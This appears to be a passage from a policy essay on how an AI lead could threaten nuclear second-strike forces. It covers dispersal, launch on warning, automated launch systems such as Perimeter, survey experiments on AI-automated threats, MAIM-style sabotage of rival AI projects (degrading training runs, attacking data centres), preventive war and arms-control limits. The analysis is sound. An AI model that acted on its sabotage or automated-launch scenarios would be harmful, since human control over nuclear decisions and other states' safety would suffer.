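A shipyard can speed up when it has to. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Navy officer in charge of building the Columbia class said the first submarine was about 65 percent complete. At the pace of that spring, the remaining work would have taken about four years. The shipyard then introduced 24-hour shifts, raised wages and worked more closely with suppliers, and its weekly output rose to nearly 2.5 times the earlier level. *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that the Navy again expects delivery in 2028. At 2.5 times the earlier pace, the remaining four years of work would take about 19 months. That is as long as the higher estimate of the American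 lead, and building a submarine from the start would take longer.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who have all worked at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, see this slowness as a basic weakness of American defence. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they point out that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Defence planners have relied on science moving slowly enough for a weapon to stay useful throughout its life, and Generous and his co-authors expect AI to end that. They calculate, for example, that at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold already does.

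The example is a problem that AI could solve by computing, so it is better evidence for sudden advances in software than in satellites or undersea sensors. Generous and colleagues add that nobody may know how to modify today's weapons to fix a weakness that AI finds. They would rather prepare many different ways of retaliating, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed. They admit that this could set off an arms race.

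Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, is more hopeful about adaptation. He argues that no technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find a way to counter it. That seems likely over his 15-year horizon, but a counter found two years after an exit would come too late if the other side could have disarmed the state after one year.

### Where weaker AI is enough, and where it isn't

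Most of the quick responses need people, fuel, steel and concrete. Crews can hang metal nets over roads and take submarines to sea without AI.

A state with weaker AI would struggle most to work out what the other side could see. It might spend its money hiding launchers when the real danger was a flaw in its radio network. To be safe, it would have to protect everything, which would cost more and take longer. It would also be outmatched in any repeated contest, such as finding software flaws before the other side does or redesigning decoys each time the other side learns to recognise them.

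Stealing the better AI could narrow this gap. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies were generally thought to have reached only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. With a stolen model, China could test its own forces for weaknesses without waiting until month 17. But a state that had left an agreement to get ahead would probably guard its models better than companies did in 2025, and China would need enough chips to run the model it stole.

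### Accidents and false alarms

Several of the fastest responses make nuclear war by mistake more likely. For example, Winter-Levy writes that launchers that drive faster to avoid being hit are more likely to crash. Crews that use their radios less are harder to find, but this also makes it harder for their commanders to correct a misunderstanding.

Launch on warning is the most dangerous option because it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recount in *Out of the Loop*, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack on 26 September 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a computer error and didn't pass the report on.

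Fear of an AI lead could change how such an officer reads the same alarm. Suppose the system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and almost never misses a real attack. If the officer puts the chance of an attack on any given day at one in 100,000, he should think an alarm is about 1 percent likely to be real. If he is then told that the other side may be able to disarm his country, and he raises that estimate to one in 1,000, he should think an alarm is about 50 percent likely to be real, though neither the equipment nor the other side's plans have changed.

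Software can make this fear worse. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators gave it mainly data that fitted their suspicions, and its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. A state that had fallen behind in AI might have to rely on a warning system it trusted less, or might place too much trust in one.

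A government therefore has to weigh the risk of a first strike against the risk of an accidental war. If it saw a 2 percent chance of a first strike during the window, and launch on warning would halve that chance, the policy would be worth having only if it added less than one percentage point to the chance of an accidental war. Nobody knows either number, but leaders who had just watched a rival break an agreement would probably worry more about an attack than an accident.

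### Delegation and arms racing

A state that feared losing contact with its forces could let officers launch without a further order. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. Delegating this authority makes a cyber attack on the leadership less useful, but it lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. The Soviet Perimeter system delegated authority only under certain conditions. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker.

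The slower responses could cause an arms race. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, say that China's arsenal is on course to grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. If China added still more to ensure that some would survive, American planners would see a greater threat to their own silos and might expand their forces in turn. Winter-Levy counts the resulting distrust as a drawback, along with the expense, even if both sides' forces remain safe.

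### Would automated threats work?

A state might automate its nuclear forces for protection and then find that this also helped it in a dispute. Thomas Schelling described how a driver in a game of chicken could win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, since the other driver would then have to swerve. A computer set to launch under certain conditions might have the same effect, because fear of retaliation wouldn't stop the launch.

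Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read one of two versions of an explicit threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

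The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it, and after an explicit threat, 56 percent did. When the threat was automated rather than controlled by Putin, the average estimate of that chance was 12 percentage points higher, and the share who strongly opposed defying him rose from 11 to 20 percent. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, used less dramatic wording. Participants still found automated threats more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy them was no longer statistically significant.

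The third experiment, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who each read both variants. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both, but their support for defying Putin was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, with a computer in charge, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates or may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down.

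In their 2026 article, the researchers say that automation made the threats more credible, but they don't mention that the MPs' estimates barely differed. MPs are closer to the people who would decide, so their answers deserve more weight than the public's, but 117 is a small sample and nobody's city was really at risk. The researchers also told respondents that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to prove that to its opponent, perhaps by revealing details that would help the opponent hack it. The results are still a reason to worry that a state would keep an automated system after the danger that prompted it had passed.

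### Fear before the capability exists

A state could respond in any of these ways because it believes a rival can disarm it or soon will be able to, even if that belief is wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this belief alone could push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert, where they would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

The leading state would find it hard to correct a mistaken belief about what its AI could do. Although it could show that it had no interceptors in orbit, it couldn't easily show that its AI was unable to find trucks in old photographs. Letting Chinese experts test the system would reveal how it worked. China would therefore have to plan for an ability that it couldn't observe or rule out.

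Timing makes this more dangerous for both sides. If China's leaders expect their forces to be vulnerable in two years, their threats are more credible now than they will be then. If American leaders have found the launchers and then see nets going up, they may feel that they have to use their advantage before they lose it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore advise governments to be careful with statements about racing to build an AI wonder weapon. Even a false boast could lead a rival to put its missiles on alert.

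### Stopping the lead by sabotage

A threatened state could try to shorten the lead by sabotaging its rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In this standoff, no power tries to dominate the others with AI because each knows its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

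Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of actions that threatened states could take. It starts with spying, then moves to hidden sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Next come open cyber attacks on data centres or power plants, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep a conflict limited, states would make the ladder known in advance and build data centres far from cities. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could avoid these attacks by putting its data centres deep underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

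Sabotage could matter a good deal if the lead were short. If it delayed the leading state's AI by six months, an 11-month lead would shrink to five. But it couldn't take away satellites already in orbit or a method of analysis that already worked.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that MAIM would stay stable. If a leading state used its AI to fix software flaws and watch its staff, cyber attacks and hidden sabotage might fail, leaving only missiles. They also note that cyber attacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between states that are good at them. AI has become much better at hacking since they wrote, but the state trying to break in would have the weaker AI.

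They expect such deterrence to be temporary too, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let states train advanced AI without huge data centres. This is a bigger problem if MAIM is meant to last than if it only has to get states through one dangerous year. A more immediate problem is that MAIM works only if every important decision-maker knows about it. A president who didn't believe that China would attack data centres would not be deterred, and might treat the first attack as the start of a general war.

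Delaney, who gave this kind of deterrence about a 25 percent chance of working, points out that China could hardly sabotage American AI while racing ahead with its own. The United States would be more likely to back down if China offered to stop as well. He adds that supporters of MAIM may have to oppose the best possible security for AI companies, because a rival that can't infiltrate them covertly may attack with missiles instead.

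### Preventive war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, not because it thinks an attack is imminent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the main catastrophic risks of an AI race. They think it is most likely when the state ahead can't credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. A state that has just left an agreement would have particular trouble making that promise credible.

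Missile strikes on data centres would be the most obvious form of preventive action, but the case against them is strong even from the attacker's point of view. They would destroy computers and perhaps kill researchers, but copies of the models could survive elsewhere, so the attacker might have to strike again within a year or two. The leading state would also still have its nuclear weapons, so the threatened state would run a serious risk of nuclear war now to avoid a danger that might never arrive.

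Leaders might accept that risk if they were convinced that the alternative was defeat without a fight. Generous and colleagues warn that a gap of several months could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure, partly because nobody knows where states' red lines are. They suggest that states agree on norms for when such infrastructure is a legitimate target. Reliable nets, decoys and submarines would also help, because a government that trusted its second strike would have less reason to attack AI infrastructure.

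### Limits that states could agree beforehand

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to each other in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite. The treaty strictly limited missile defences because both sides feared that strong ones would make a first strike tempting. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite because radars and interceptor sites are large and stay in one place.

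States could limit other visible threats in a similar way, for example by capping interceptors in orbit or keeping seabed sensors out of agreed patrol areas. Satellites would be harder to limit because those that can track missile trucks can also track ships, floods and armies, so governments would not give them up. They might still agree to announce large new constellations years ahead.

A rule against trailing missile submarines would be harder to enforce, because a state can complain only about the trailing it detects. It would also favour China, whose submarines are easier to find. The US Navy would have to give up a mission it has practised since the Cold War. Washington might still accept the rule in exchange for Chinese limits on AI, or because Chinese leaders who trusted their submarines to survive would have less reason to adopt a launch-on-warning policy.

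States could also promise not to break into each other's nuclear command systems. Inspectors couldn't verify compliance, but the promise would still give spies who wanted only conventional military secrets a clear reason to stay out, provided each state kept its nuclear and conventional networks separate enough for an intruder to tell them apart. Limits on automation could build on existing policy commitments. Schwartz and Horowitz note that China, France, Britain and the United States have made commitments to limit AI in nuclear command. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, isn't on their list.

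The hidden breakthrough is the hardest threat to limit. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI inspectors that would examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing secrets. Such an inspector might confirm that a declared data centre wasn't analysing images of missile bases, but it couldn't check undeclared computers. Delaney mentions that the United States could build its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would accept such a strict limit.

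These limits would be of little use if they lapsed on the day a state left the AI agreement. They would need a separate treaty, with a notice period longer than the time it takes to build what they forbid. The parties could also agree in advance on what each may do after an exit, such as how many submarines and launchers a threatened state may send out. If China dispersed its launchers a week after an exit, American officers would then have less reason to mistake the move for preparation for an attack.
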